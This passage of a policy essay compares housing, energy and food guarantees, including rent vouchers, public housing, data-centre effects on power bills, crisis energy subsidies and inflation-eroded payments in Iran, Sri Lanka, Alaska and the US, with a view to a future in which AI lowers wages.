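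In *How Do Changes in Housing Voucher Design Affect Rent and Neighborhood Quality?*, Collinson and Ganong (2018) studied changes in the maximum rent a voucher covers, rather than in the number of vouchers. A $1 increase in this ceiling raised the rents of voucher homes by 46 cents over six years, while the measured quality of the homes and neighbourhoods rose by only 5 cents. Using a second method and a far more detailed survey of the homes, they estimated a rent increase of 47 cents and found no significant improvement in quality.

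This happens because a tenant typically pays 30% of her income and the government pays the rest, up to the ceiling. If the ceiling is $1,100 and her landlord raises the rent from $900 to $1,000, she pays nothing extra and has no reason to move. Officials are supposed to refuse unreasonable rents, but they can't catch them all. The 46% figure is the share landlords capture of an increase in the ceiling, not of the whole voucher.

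Better rules can reduce the problem. In 2011 Dallas replaced its single ceiling on rent support with one for each postcode, higher in expensive areas and lower in cheap ones. Tenants who signed new leases moved to neighbourhoods with noticeably less crime and poverty, at no net cost to the government.

### When support stops following rents

Tenants can also lose support even if landlords capture no more of it than before. After the cuts of 2011 and 2012, British governments froze the caps on private tenants' support from 2016 to 2020. They reset the caps to the 30th percentile of local rents in 2020, froze them until 2024, then reset them again and began another freeze in April 2025.

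Suppose rent support is capped at £600 a month, which just covers a tenant's rent. If rents rise by 5% a year for four years and the cap stays the same, her rent reaches £729 and she has to pay the extra £129 a month herself. More people now face this risk. According to the UK Housing Review (2024), private tenants made up about a fifth of claimants in the early 1990s and more than a third of the 5.3 million claimants in 2022/23.

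During the freeze of 2016–20, by contrast, the government made most social landlords in England cut their rents by 1% a year. This protected tenants of public homes from the rent increases that private tenants faced, but left social landlords with less money for repairs and building.

### Would plain cash raise rents as much?

All these payments depend on renting a home, and many rise with the rent. A tenant with a basic income would keep whatever she saved by finding a cheaper flat. IPP's *Housing benefits* attributes landlords' large share of the French benefits to two causes: the money is earmarked for housing, and housing supply responds slowly. Grislain-Letrémy and Trevien think merging housing benefits into a single general payment might reduce the effect on rents, but would not remove it unless supply grew.

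With one change, the earlier formula also covers cash. Let $m$ be the share of each extra dollar that people would spend on housing at existing rents. Landlords then gain $m/(e_D + e_S)$ of each dollar paid out. The table keeps $e_D$ at 0.6 and assumes that $m$ is 0.3.

| City | Supply elasticity | Landlords' share of a rent subsidy | Landlords' share of plain cash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical city that builds very slowly | 0.20 | 75% | 38% |
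| Miami | 0.60 | 50% | 25% |
| Average American metropolitan area | 1.75 | 26% | 13% |
| Wichita | 5.45 | 10% | 5% |

Even 30 cents may be too high. In the American trials that Sam Altman helped finance, people who received $1,000 a month spent on average only $52 a month more on rent than the comparison group, according to OpenResearch's *Housing Access and Retention*. If $m$ is about 0.05, landlords would get roughly 6% of the cash even in the slow-building city. But the payments lasted only three years, and people who know their money will stop may hesitate to sign a more expensive lease. There were also too few recipients to affect market rents.

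An experiment in the 1970s did cover whole local markets, offering housing payments to everyone with a low enough income in Green Bay, Wisconsin, and South Bend, Indiana. Recipients had to live in homes that met minimum standards, but the amount they received did not depend on what they paid for housing. Eriksen and Ross report that rents did not rise significantly compared with similar cities, and that landlords did more repairs to meet the standards. This is the most encouraging result for advocates of cash, though it comes from two mid-sized Midwestern cities half a century ago.

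More recent evidence comes from minimum wage rises, which, like a basic income, give people money they can spend as they like. *Do Landlords Respond to Wage Policy?* (Bowdle, 2025) compared apartment buildings in the same metropolitan area, some subject to a new minimum wage and some not. A 10% rise in the minimum wage raised asking rents by 0.31% over two months, and by about 0.5% in cheaper buildings. Both effects then faded. Borg, Gentile Passaro and Hermo (2022) matched neighbourhoods to the places where their residents worked and found a somewhat larger effect, with landlords taking about 9 to 11 cents of each extra dollar earned. These results may not carry over to a basic income, which would reach all tenants at once rather than only some.

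The effect of Alaska's yearly dividend on prices there remains uncertain. Jones and Marinescu (2022) could not find states similar enough to Alaska for a good comparison.

The taxes that fund a national scheme would also affect where rents rise. Karl Widerquist, a philosopher who supports basic income, argues in *Will Basic Income Cause Rent to Increase?* that rents would rise in poorer areas, where most people would gain, and fall in richer ones, where most people would pay more in tax than they receive. He expects landlords to capture some of the money and would tax land values to recover it.

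*Universal Basic Income and the City* (Esmkhani, Favilukis and Van Nieuwerburgh, 2019) uses a preliminary model of New York and finds that paying each household $5,000 a year lowers rents by 3.8%, or by 9.0% if the taxes that fund it fall more heavily on the rich. The average home also gets smaller. In the model, rents fall because people work less and the city becomes poorer, so the result has little bearing on a future in which people have lost their wages anyway.

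A voucher only helps a renter who can find a landlord to accept it. A randomised trial in Philadelphia gave some poor renters cash and others vouchers, with both amounts meant to keep rent below 30% of income. NLIHC's *Study Compares Direct-to-Tenant Cash Assistance and Housing Vouchers in Philadelphia* (2025) reports that everyone given cash could use it, after an average of 21 days. Only 75% of the voucher group ever managed to use theirs, after an average of 110 days. Cash cut forced moves by 63% within a year, while vouchers took two years to achieve a similar reduction. Vouchers improved the condition of renters' homes more, probably because an inspector had to approve each one. Both kinds of support went towards homes that already existed.

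### Does public building add homes?

Public building adds fewer homes overall when it displaces private building. In 2005 the economists Todd Sinai and Joel Waldfogel estimated that every three subsidised homes in American towns and cities displaced two private ones. They found less displacement in larger places and where many people were waiting for public housing. Michael Eriksen and Stuart Rosenthal found in 2010 that a fall in private rental building offset almost all the homes built with American tax credits for low-income housing.

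If two-thirds displacement applied to the University College London plan, its 1.5 million new homes would add only half a million to Britain's stock. At £189,000 per home built, the government would spend £567,000 for each home added. It would still own all 1.5 million, and their tenants would still pay low rents, but everyone else looking for a flat would benefit much less than if all 1.5 million homes were additional.

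Subsidised building can also be expensive. The libertarian Cato Institute's *Reforming Housing Assistance* cites a study in which American programmes that paid private owners to build cost at least 44% more than vouchers for homes that would rent for the same amount on the open market. The extra cost is a serious problem if the aim is to house a given number of people cheaply, but the comparison leaves out any fall in other tenants' rents when the total number of homes rises.

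### Vienna and Singapore

Vienna keeps a larger share of its homes out of the ordinary rental market than almost any other rich city. The city owns about 220,000 flats, and limited-profit associations own roughly as many. About half the population lives in these homes. The associations set rents to cover the cost of a building and must put most of any surplus back into housing.

*Hidden income* (Kluge, Kucsera and Lorenz, 2024), a paper for the market-liberal think tank Agenda Austria, estimates that tenants in Austria's council, co-operative and rent-regulated homes pay up to 30% less than they would on the free market. The benefit does not go mainly to the poor. Even the richest households gain, and tenants who pay market rents are not systematically richer than those who don't.

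Much of this is deliberate. Vienna's income limits are high enough for most residents to qualify, the city checks income only when a tenant moves in, and close relatives can often take over the lease. These rules keep council estates from housing only poor people, which is an advantage for anyone who shares Coote's hope that services will build solidarity. But applicants for a municipal flat must normally have lived in Vienna for two years and then have to wait, so new arrivals start in the private market, where rents are highest.

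Singapore mostly sells its public homes. Around four-fifths of residents live in flats built by the Housing and Development Board, and about nine in ten of those households own their flats on 99-year leases. The state owns most of the land, partly because it acquired much of it cheaply in the decades after independence. It sells new flats below market price, and owners can normally resell them on the open market after at least five years. Resale buyers pay far more, sometimes over a million Singapore dollars.

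Singapore's new public flats come with more conditions than Vienna's. Applicants generally have to be citizens with incomes below a ceiling, so the city's many migrant workers can't buy one. Single people must wait until they are 35, and ethnic quotas limit who may buy in each block. Buyers often wait three or four years while the Housing and Development Board builds their flat.

Austria and Singapore both designed their housing systems for people with jobs. Austria has long charged a 1% levy on wages to help fund housing subsidies, and Singaporeans pay for their flats largely out of compulsory savings from their wages. If AI pushed wages down, both governments would need another source of money. But the homes they have already built would remain, and maintaining a paid-off building costs far less than paying market rent for its residents.

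### Britain's Right to Buy

Public homes remain public only as long as governments choose to keep them. About a third of the British population lived in social housing in the early 1980s, but only about a sixth did by the mid-2010s.

Britain had some 6.5 million council homes in 1980 and has about two million now. The main cause of the fall was the Right to Buy, which Margaret Thatcher's government introduced that year. It let council tenants buy their homes at a discount of 33% after three years, rising to 50% after twenty. Later governments raised the maximum discount to 60% for houses and 70% for flats. Councils in England have sold about two million homes under the scheme. Councils also transferred many homes to housing associations, which still let them at social rents.

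Councils replaced few of the homes they sold, partly because the government limited how much of the proceeds they could spend on building. Many buyers later sold to landlords. A 2017 survey of English councils by the magazine *Inside Housing* found that private landlords owned about 40% of the flats the councils had sold. Some tenants in those flats claim housing benefit, so the government now pays market rents for homes that councils once owned.

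The Right to Buy was a large one-off gift of capital to the tenants who bought their homes. A family that had paid rent for decades gained an asset it could sell, borrow against or leave to its children, and no later minister could raise its rent. But the government could make this gift only once per home, to whoever was living there at the time, and people who needed a council home twenty years later had fewer to apply for.

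Public ownership was weak protection because the Right to Buy was popular. Sitting tenants had votes and much to gain, while many of those who lost out were children or not yet born. Scotland ended the scheme in 2016 and Wales in 2019. England has kept it but sharply cut the maximum discounts in 2024.

### When to build and when to pay

Governments have a better reason to add supply in housing than in food, because builders respond slowly and a vacant flat in Wichita cannot house someone in Miami. If cheaper automated goods leave people with more to spend on scarce goods such as housing, the shortage will matter more. Public building helps most where homes rent for far more than they cost to build but private companies are not building them. There the state displaces little private construction, and it can often change the planning rules that block its own projects. Where private builders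 already respond quickly, cash support houses people sooner than public building does, and landlords capture less of the money through higher rents.

*Housing Poverty and Inequality in Europe* (Bérard and Trannoy, 2023) lists reduced mobility among the drawbacks researchers have found in social housing. In England, Trust for London put the average social rent at £96 a week, about £40 below the market level, so a tenant who left for a private flat elsewhere would pay about £2,000 a year more in rent. This gives tenants a strong reason to stay, even in a town whose employers have closed.

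Public homes can discourage people from moving, and AI could make this drawback larger. Many people pay high rents because they need to live near their work. If they no longer had jobs, those with a cash guarantee could move to places where homes are cheap and easy to build, which would ease rents in the cities they left. A cheap public flat in the city centre would give them a reason to stay. Others would have good reasons to stay anyway, such as family or a hospital, and for them a secure home would be worth more than the freedom to leave.

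Waiting lists are hard to blame on public ownership alone, because rent support can have them too. Americans who got their first housing voucher in 1998 had waited 28 months on average, because Congress funds a fixed number of vouchers. Any guarantee that reaches only some of the people who qualify needs a waiting list, whether it provides homes or money. Building homes can shorten the list over the years, but the government still needs to pay people's rent in the meantime.

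## Energy: free allowances, price caps and payments compared

Energy is easier to hand out than housing. Most homes in rich countries already have a metered electricity connection, so a government can credit each household with a fixed quantity of power, which is hard to resell. But few homes can store much electricity, and households can't put off heating in a cold week, so they have little protection when prices jump. They also share the grid with data centres, so the growth of AI could itself raise their bills.

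### Have data centres raised household bills?

Extra demand raises wholesale prices when the grid has to run more expensive power stations. But much of a household's bill pays for wires and power stations that cost the same however much power people use, and a large new customer pays part of that cost.

Until 2024 the second effect may have been stronger. In *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?*, Watten, Bistline and Blanford (2026) estimate that data-centre growth between 2019 and 2024 lowered average American household rates by about 6%. Companies may prefer states where power is getting cheaper, so the study uses a 1947 highway plan to help isolate the effect of data centres on rates. Fibre-optic cables largely follow those highways and attract data centres, while the plan should have little other effect on today's electricity prices. The method is rather indirect, and the plan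 predicts data-centre locations only moderately well. Watten and colleagues also warn that shortages of turbines, transformers or permits could reverse the result.

Other researchers find small increases. An MIT paper estimates that data centres raised US residential power rates by 2.1% between 2010 and 2024, with larger effects at investor-owned utilities and none at co-operatives (EconoTimes, *MIT Paper Estimates Data Centers Raised U.S. Residential Power Rates 2.1%*, 2026). Vishrut Rana, Christian Kaps and Serguei Netessine studied 385 data centres and attribute about 4% of the rise in household prices between 2020 and 2025 to them (Nordqvist, *Data centers had different effects on industrial and household power prices*, 2026). This comes to 0.17 cents per kilowatt-hour (kWh), or $1.70 a month for a home that uses 1,000 kWh a month.

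The effect looks larger where the grid is short of capacity. PJM, which runs the grid across 13 states and Washington, DC, holds auctions that pay power stations to be available when demand peaks. According to Monitoring Analytics' *Market Monitor Report* (2026), data centres accounted for $29.4 billion, or 46%, of the charges from the last four auctions. These charges reflect forecast data centres as well as existing ones, so customers can pay for demand that never arrives. Utility Dive (2026) puts the cost at $10.48 per megawatt-hour in the first seven months of 2026, or 9% of the wholesale price. If its supplier passed on exactly that amount, a home using 1,000 kWh a month would pay about $10 more each month.

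The DC Office of the People's Counsel (2025) calculated that the 2025/26 auction added $10 a month, or 9%, to household bills in Washington. Data centres are not the only reason for high auction prices. The Office also blamed a fall in supply, which was partly due to a change in how PJM counts the capacity of power stations.

Texas may face larger increases later. *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices* (Zhou, Xia and colleagues, 2026) modelled 371 announced projects that would together draw 38.9 gigawatts by 2030. In the model, household costs rise by 1.64 cents per kWh in summer, or by 0.92 cents if companies can build gas plants beside the data centres. Developers may not build everything they announce, but even a quarter of the planned load would cause about 60% of the increase in wholesale costs.

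Up to 2025, the average national effect was probably small, and researchers disagree even about its direction. The PJM and Texas figures are better evidence of what happens when demand grows faster than supply. Monitoring Analytics wants data centres to buy their capacity in a separate auction, which would protect households without a subsidy. Anthropic has promised to cover consumer price increases caused by its data centres, but EconoTimes notes that such announcements contain no before-and-after figures for household bills.

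### Three designs from the 2022–23 price crisis

Russia's invasion of Ukraine led to a much larger price shock. The average gas price for a German single-family home rose from 7.06 cents per kWh in 2021 to 20.04 cents in late 2022, according to the Center on Global Energy Policy's *Understanding Germany's Gas Price Brake* (2023). A fixed payment that covered the whole gas bill in 2021 would have covered only about a third of the bill by then.

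Germany's "gas price brake" charged households 12 cents per kWh for 80% of their past use. The government paid the rest of the price on that quantity:

$$\text{payment} = 0.8 \times \text{past use} \times (\text{price} - 12\text{ cents})$$

A household with past use of 15,000 kWh and a price of 20 cents per kWh received 12,000 × 8 cents, or €960. The payment did not depend on its current gas use. If the household turned down the heating and used 3,000 kWh less, it still received €960 and also saved the full 20 cents on each kWh, or €600.

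Britain's Energy Price Guarantee lowered the price of every unit instead. Suppliers charged the reduced rate and the government reimbursed them. This brought the average annual bill down from £3,549 to £2,500, according to the National Audit Office's *Energy bills support* (2023). Households that used more energy still paid more, because the £2,500 was not a limit on individual bills. Separately, Ofgem's *Energy Bill Support Scheme* describes a £400 discount for around 28 million households between October 2022 and March 2023, regardless of how much energy they used.

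The table applies all three designs to German prices. It makes each worth €960 to the example home, which puts the capped price at 13.6 cents, and assumes that homes use as much energy as before.

| | German brake | Cap on the unit price | Flat payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help for a home using 5,000 kWh | €320 | €320 | €960 |
| Help for a home using 15,000 kWh | €960 | €960 | €960 |
| Help for a home using 30,000 kWh | €1,920 | €1,920 | €960 |
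| Saving from using one kWh less | 20 cents | 13.6 cents | 20 cents |
| Help for the 15,000 kWh home if the price reaches 30 cents | €2,160 | €2,460 | €960 |

The flat payment does the most for people in small homes but leaves them exposed if prices rise again. A unit-price cap protects them from that but weakens their reason to save energy. The German brake protects them and keeps that reason, but it gives households in large houses far more than those in small flats.

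The brake also gave suppliers a reason to raise prices. Suppose the family has cut its use to 12,000 kWh and its supplier raises the price from 20 to 25 cents per kWh. The bill and the government's payment both rise by €600, so the family pays nothing extra. American landlords have a similar incentive when a tenant's voucher covers a rent increase.

*The Gas Price Brake Increases Gas Prices* (Brunninger, Dertwinkel-Kalt and colleagues, 2024) tested this by comparing gas contracts offered in Germany with those in Austria, which had no brake, and found that the brake increased annual gas costs in Germany. Incumbent suppliers caused the whole increase by charging up to 90% more than they otherwise would have, while newer rivals did not exploit the scheme.

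### What the crisis schemes achieved

Britain spent £36.3 billion on its household schemes, according to the UK government's *Domestic energy affordability support schemes*. If the £400 discount reached all 28 million households, it would account for about £11 billion of that, and the price guarantee would account for most of the rest.

The money reached people quickly, and little of it was lost to fraud or error. The National Audit Office's *Energy bills support* (2024) reports an official estimate that these losses were 0.7% of payments, across household and business schemes that cost £44 billion. It also reports an estimate that the price guarantee and the discount kept 289,000 households in England out of fuel poverty, which is few for the money if the aim was to reduce fuel poverty. The schemes also protected millions of other people from very large bills, but the National Audit Office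 thought some of the support may have gone to people who did not need it.

Public First's *Closing the Fuel Poverty Gap* (2025) estimates that a fixed £400 payment to households eligible for Britain's Warm Home Discount, an existing rebate for poorer people, would reduce fuel poverty about as much as a 30% discount on unit prices and cost about £0.5 billion less a year. But eligibility currently depends on receiving benefits, so Public First would prefer to base payments on income. These would start at £700 for the poorest households and taper off at an income of £30,000 a year, with extra for disabled people.

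It is less clear that keeping the full price on each unit saved much energy. The Hertie School's *Energy crisis* (2023) reports that German gas use, including by industry and power stations, fell by 23% in the second half of 2022, but this was before the brake took effect. Clean Energy Wire describes data on more than 100,000 German apartment buildings, which suggest that solidarity during the war reduced heating more than prices did. In a survey and field experiment with one German gas supplier, most customers did not understand the brake's incentives, and those who understood them barely responded.

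So the German formula's main theoretical advantage over a price cap may have made little difference that winter. It could matter more over several years, because people would have time to insulate their homes. Insulation that costs €3,000 and saves 3,000 kWh a year pays for itself in five years at 20 cents per kWh, but takes more than seven years at 13.6 cents.

### South Africa's free 50 kilowatt-hours

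South Africa has had a permanent free allowance since 2003. Free Basic Electricity gives poor households 50 kWh a month through the municipalities that register them. This is worth about 119 rand a month at the 2026/27 rate given in Energize's *NERSA flags municipal funding challenges in free basic electricity system*.

Most of the households meant to get the free electricity don't receive it. Polity's *Casting some light* (2025) reports that in 2022 the National Treasury provided funding for 10.9 million households. Municipalities identified 2.6 million, and 1.75 million received the electricity, about one in six of those funded. The programme cost about 14 billion rand that year, or 8,000 rand for each household that received the electricity. That is more than five times the value of the allowance, even at the 2026/27 rate.

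Coverage has hardly improved since. In August 2026 the electricity minister, Kgosientsho Ramokgopa, estimated that about 10 million households could qualify but only two million were registered, according to Briefly's *Free Electricity For Pensioners*.

Daily Investor's *South Africa's free electricity crisis* reports that Ramokgopa blames execution by municipalities rather than funding. The money arrives in a general grant that councils can spend on other things, so the many councils in severe financial distress have little reason to look for more people who qualify. Stats SA's *Alleviating poverty* adds that each municipality sets its own test of who counts as poor, based largely on what it can afford.

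Households that owe the municipality money cannot apply, although poverty often leads to debt. Briefly's *Free Electricity for Qualifying SA Households* lists illegal connections as another major obstacle, since households without a registered supply cannot claim.

The 50 kWh allowance is also too small. Nhlanhla Ngidi, head of energy at the South African Local Government Association, has said that poor households typically use 300 to 400 kWh a month, according to Mining Weekly's *Salga energy head calls for post-election review of free basic electricity scheme*. The allowance still provides 50 kWh when prices rise, but it covers less of a family's needs once the family owns a fridge and a stove. Ramokgopa has said that the 2003 figure is no longer relevant, and the government proposes to raise it.

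Those who do receive the electricity seem to benefit. A study summarised by Econ3x3 associates the subsidy with cleaner cooking, more purchases of essential appliances, and small improvements in literacy and numeracy. Some of this may reflect how well municipalities are run.

Brazil instead uses a national register of poor families. When its new allowance began in July 2025, the government expected 4.5 million families that use no more than 80 kWh a month to pay nothing for power, and another 17.1 million to get their first 80 kWh free, according to Itabira Online. A national register may miss some eligible families, but it means that decisions about who counts as poor aren't left to a bankrupt council.

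### Australia's free midday power

Australia has so much rooftop solar that electricity is often very cheap in the middle of the day, but people who rent or live in flats usually have no roof of their own for panels. Since July 2026, households in New South Wales, South Australia and south-east Queensland have been able to choose a tariff with three free hours a day. The Australian Government's *Solar Sharer Offer* sets a limit of 24 kWh in that window, roughly what a five-person household uses in a day. All but the smallest retailers must offer the tariff. Customers need a smart meter and still pay a daily supply charge and the usual rates for power at other times.

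Victoria started its own version in October, with free power from 11am to 2pm (Vorrath, 2026, *Another state launches Solar Sharer offer, amid fresh warnings of drawbacks*).

The scheme is only months old, so the savings are still forecasts. IEEFA's *Solar sharers* (2026), from an energy research institute, estimates that households could save hundreds or even thousands of dollars a year if they move their use into the free hours. Someone who works away from home and can't set the washing machine or water heater to run at noon will save much less. (People who have lost their jobs would at least be at home to use it.)

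Renew's *Sharing the solar boom* raises the concern that free power might discourage people from buying solar panels or batteries. The concern is more convincing for panels, which produce most when grid power is free. A battery could become a better investment, because its owner can charge it for free at noon and use the power in the evening.

### When a free block of energy is better than money

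A free block protects people best when prices are volatile and the government is slow to raise cash benefits. It can also keep the power on for a family that uses a prepayment meter and has already spent its cash on rent. When there is spare power, as on a sunny Australian afternoon, the block is cheap to provide and worth far more to a household than it costs to supply.

Money works better when energy needs differ for reasons the government can't see, or when local officials are unreliable. South Africa's national social security agency already pays old-age grants in cash. Adding 119 rand a month to those grants would reach pensioners without needing a municipal register, though it would miss poor households that receive no grant.

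How much energy a free block wastes depends on its size. With a block of 50 kWh, nearly every South African household uses more than that and pays the full price for its last unit, so it has as much reason to save as before. If the block were 350 kWh, a family using 300 could leave a heater on for another 50 kWh without paying more. Unlimited free or very cheap energy leads to even more waste, which is one reason Iran replaced much of its energy subsidy with cash in 2010 and Gulf states have been raising prices that they long kept low.

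A government could remove the waste by paying households for free units they don't use. The block would then be a cash payment that rises with the price of energy, much like the German brake. To make this permanent, the government would have to base the number of free units on something like household size and climate, because basing it on each home's recent use would reward people for using more. It would also need to calculate the payment from an average market price, so that no supplier could increase its own subsidy by charging more.

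Suppliers that have to provide free energy without full compensation may invest too little, because they have less money for power stations and repairs. Even with full compensation, a free block adds no generating capacity. If data centres and households compete for scarce power, the block moves the higher cost from households to the government, which will have to pay more each year until someone builds more supply or data centres pay for their own.

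## Which guarantee keeps its value and survives politics

A guarantee can fail because its value erodes or because politicians cut it. Inflation can erode a fixed payment without anyone deciding to reduce it. At 2% inflation, the payment loses about a third of its value in twenty years. To cut a guarantee, politicians have to veto it, tighten its rules or leave it out of the budget, so people know whom to blame.

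### Iran's swap of cheap fuel for cash

Before 2010, Iranians received much of their state support as very cheap fuel and bread. The IMF's *Iran to Cut Oil Subsidies in Energy Reform* put the hidden energy subsidy at about $4,000 a year for the average household. On 19 December 2010, the government cut these subsidies and began paying cash instead, as Brookings' *Iran Subsidy Reform Amid Regional Turmoil* describes.

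According to the economist Djavad Salehi-Isfahani (2010), petrol went from 1,000 rials a litre (about 10 cents) to 4,000 for the first 60 litres a month and 7,000 after that, and diesel went from 165 rials to at least 1,500. The government had already put the first payment into people's bank accounts but kept it locked until the day prices rose. IWPR, a news charity, reported queues at cash machines until the early hours, apparently because people feared the government might freeze the money.

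From then on each person received 455,000 rials a month, about $45 at the time, according to the Financial Tribune. This was about 28% of median income per person. According to a policy paper from the Economic Research Forum, the payments let the largest energy price rises in history take effect without unrest.

But the government paid out far more than the higher prices brought in, and it printed money to cover the gap. International sanctions also tightened. Official inflation was roughly 21%, 31% and 35% over the next three years, which cut the payment's value from $45 to about $21, or 47% of the original.

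It is hard to tell how much of this inflation came from the payments. IISD's *Recent Developments in Iran's Energy Subsidy Reform* attributes the country's economic troubles mostly to sanctions. Either way, indexation alone would not have saved the scheme, because the government would have had to print even more money to pay for each increase.

Meanwhile, the fuel subsidy grew again because the new energy prices were also fixed in rials. Inflation made fuel cheaper relative to other goods, and within three years Iranian energy prices were again well below world levels.

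The basic cash payment stayed at 455,000 rials for more than a decade. In January 2026, during protests over the cost of living, the government announced a monthly credit of 10 million rials per person that could be spent only on basic goods, mainly food. The credit was worth about $7, while the cash payment was worth about 30 cents at the same exchange rate. Like the cash payment, the credit is a fixed sum that inflation can erode.

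### Sri Lanka's frozen food stamps

Sri Lanka's experience shows that a voucher can lose value as badly as cash. The country began rationing subsidised rice during the Second World War, and at first everyone was entitled to it. When the government sharply raised the price of the ration in 1953, a general strike followed and the prime minister resigned. Later governments reduced the ration, then excluded income-tax payers, and in January 1978 limited it to the poorer half of the population.

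In September 1979 Sri Lanka's government replaced the ration with food stamps. Each month, a household with an income of 300 rupees or less got stamps worth 25 rupees for each child under 8, 20 rupees for each child aged 8 to 12 and 15 rupees for everyone older. It also got a stamp for kerosene. *Food Stamps Value Decreases*, a 1988 article in the *Economic Review*, reports that the stamps later lost value.

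| | 1979 | 1983 | 1986 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer prices in Colombo (1979 = 100) | 100 | 188 | 240 |
| Food stamps for a child under 8 | Rs 25 | Rs 25 | Rs 25 |
| Income limit for full benefits | Rs 300 | Rs 300 | Rs 300 |
| Kerosene stamp | Rs 9.50 | Rs 15.60 | Rs 21.23 |
| Share of population receiving food stamps | 50.1% | 46.5% | 42.5% |

Food prices rose even faster than other prices, and by 1986 the food stamps had lost about 60% of their value. The kerosene stamp nearly kept pace with general inflation because the government kept raising it. Both were vouchers that went to much the same households in the same years, so the difference came from the decision to raise one and not the other.

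The frozen income limit also did harm, because a family whose wages only kept up with prices could cross 300 rupees and lose its stamps without being any better off. The number of children under 8 receiving stamps fell by about three-quarters between 1980 and 1986, while the number of older recipients rose. Birth rates can't explain a fall that large, so families probably struggled to add newborns to the register.

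The new scheme was better targeted than the old one. Edirisinghe (1987), in *The food stamp scheme in Sri Lanka*, found that the poorest 40% of households received two-thirds of the money, up from half. But food subsidies fell from a peak of 6% of national income to about 1% by 1984. On these figures, the subsidies reaching the poorest 40% fell from about 3% of national income to about 0.7%.

The economy grew by 6.5% a year in the first years of the scheme, and nearly three-quarters of households ate at least as much as before. But the poorest fifth's intake fell from an already low 1,490 calories a day to 1,368.

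Many recipients prefer food to money, especially when prices are high. *Beneficiary views on cash and in-kind payments* (2020) followed households in Ethiopia's main safety-net programme over several years. Most wanted some or all of their payment in food, even though it took longer to collect than cash, and no more than 17% wanted only cash in any year. People who lived near markets were more likely to want cash. The International Growth Centre's *In-kind transfers as insurance* cites an Indian survey in which 67% preferred food to cash of equal value.

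### Alaska's shrinking dividend

Alaska pays a yearly dividend to almost every resident. A 1976 constitutional amendment directs at least a quarter of the state's mineral royalties and similar revenue into a Permanent Fund, and nobody can spend the principal without another amendment. The fund's investment income has no such protection.

The Alaska Supreme Court's *Wielechowski v. State of Alaska* (2017) explains the dividend formula. The state adds up the fund's net income over five years and takes 21% of the total. Half of that goes to dividends, which eligible residents share equally. If the fund earned $5 billion a year, 630,000 people would get about $4,170 each.

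In 2016 Alaska's legislature set aside an estimated $1.362 billion for the Permanent Fund dividend, as the formula required. Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of it because the state was short of money, and each resident got $1,022. The legislature could have overridden the veto with a three-quarters vote, but it never held one.

One serving legislator and two former ones sued, arguing that the 1976 amendment let the formula send money to residents automatically, without being subject to a veto. The court disagreed. Alaska's constitution generally forbids committing revenue to a particular purpose in advance, and the court held that the amendment made no exception for spending the fund's income. The dividend therefore has to go through the ordinary budget every year. The Alaska Department of Law's *Alaska Supreme Court Upholds Governor's Veto* (2017) pointed out that the ruling also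 made the legislature's own reduction in 2017 lawful.

| Year | Payment per person |
|---|---|
| 2018 | $1,600 |
| 2019 | $1,606 |
| 2020 | $992 |
| 2021 | $1,114 |
| 2022 | $3,284 |
| 2023 | $1,312 |
| 2024 | $1,702 |
| 2025 | $1,000 |
| 2026 | $1,200 |

The figures up to 2024 come from the Alaska Department of Revenue's *Summary of Dividend Applications & Payments*, and the 2025 figure comes from the tax-software company TaxSlayer Pro. Some of the totals include one-off energy relief. In 2026 the legislature set a dividend of $1,000 and added $200 in energy relief, according to *Alaska to Pay Nearly 600,000 Residents $1,000 PFD Plus $200 Energy Relief* (2026).

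Keithley (2026), who campaigns against the cuts, estimates in *PFD cuts leave money on the table* that the formula would have paid roughly $3,900 in 2026. Each person loses about $2,700 regardless of income, so a family of four loses about $10,800. Alaska has no state income tax, and its politicians have found it easier to shrink the dividend than to introduce one.

The dividend has also lost purchasing power. The first payment, in 1982, was $1,000 as well, and American prices have more than tripled since then. Even so, the state has paid a dividend every year.

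### American food stamps and cash welfare

American food stamps, now called the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), are much better protected against inflation than Sri Lanka's were. Every October the government adjusts the maximum benefit to the cost of a fixed basket of cheap food, but that did not protect the programme from cuts.

A law signed in July 2025 extended SNAP's work requirements to people aged 55 to 64 and to parents whose youngest child is at least 14. It will also require many states to pay part of the cost of benefits for the first time. In 2021 officials raised benefits by 21% by revising the food basket used to set them, and the new law bars another revision that would increase costs. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that the law would reduce federal spending on SNAP by about $187 billion over ten years, or roughly a fifth.

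In November 2025 SNAP benefits stopped arriving, the first time the program had lapsed like this. Congress had not agreed a budget, much of the federal government had shut down, and the Department of Agriculture withheld that month's payments to about 42 million people. Judges ordered it to use its reserves. Some states paid in full for a few days, while others paid part or nothing. Full benefits resumed when the shutdown ended on 12 November.

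Social Security pensions, which are paid in cash, arrived as usual throughout the shutdown. A standing law funds them without a yearly vote in Congress. SNAP and Alaska's dividend both depend on a yearly budget, so politicians can withhold the money or bargain over it each year.

Cash welfare for poor American families has done far worse than either SNAP or Social Security. States set their own benefit levels and mostly failed to raise them with prices, so the typical maximum payment lost about half its value between 1970 and the mid-1990s. In 1996 Congress replaced the entitlement with a fixed grant to states of $16.5 billion a year, set a five-year limit on federally funded help and let states spend much of the money on other things. Prices have roughly doubled since, so the grant has also lost about half its value. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a left-leaning think tank,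 calculates that 68 of every 100 poor families with children received cash welfare in 1996, compared with 21 in 2020.

Comparing SNAP only with cash welfare would suggest that in-kind help is safer than cash, but comparing it with Social Security would suggest the opposite.

### What voters are willing to fund

Voters might still defend goods more readily than cash. Liscow and Pershing (2022), in *Why Is So Much Redistribution In-Kind and Not in Cash?*, asked a sample of Americans to choose between giving poor people cash and giving them a benefit they could spend only on a bundle of necessities. Respondents overwhelmingly chose the necessities, mostly because they doubted that the poor would spend cash on the right things. Majorities in almost every group agreed, although a separate sample of highly educated people did not. Some respondents first read an argument for letting people choose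 for themselves, which moved opinion towards cash but did not reverse the result.

Poor respondents preferred to receive cash, but less strongly than the public preferred to give necessities. According to the experiment's 2020 registration, a sizable minority of the poor respondents wanted the restricted benefit, and many of these expected it to help them control their own spending.

The public was also willing to give more in kind than in cash, and poor respondents seemed to prefer the larger restricted benefit to the smaller cash one. Suppose voters would fund either $100 in cash or $120 in necessities, and a recipient values each dollar of necessities at 90 cents. The necessities are worth $108 to her, so she is better off with them. The textbook case for cash depends on both options having the same budget, but voters may not fund them equally.

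Americans made the survey's hypothetical choice in April 2020, at the start of the pandemic. Their responses are better evidence about which scheme could pass than about which would last. The 2025 cuts to SNAP show that a general preference for necessities doesn't stop politicians from reducing a programme that supplies them.

### Does it matter more who is covered?

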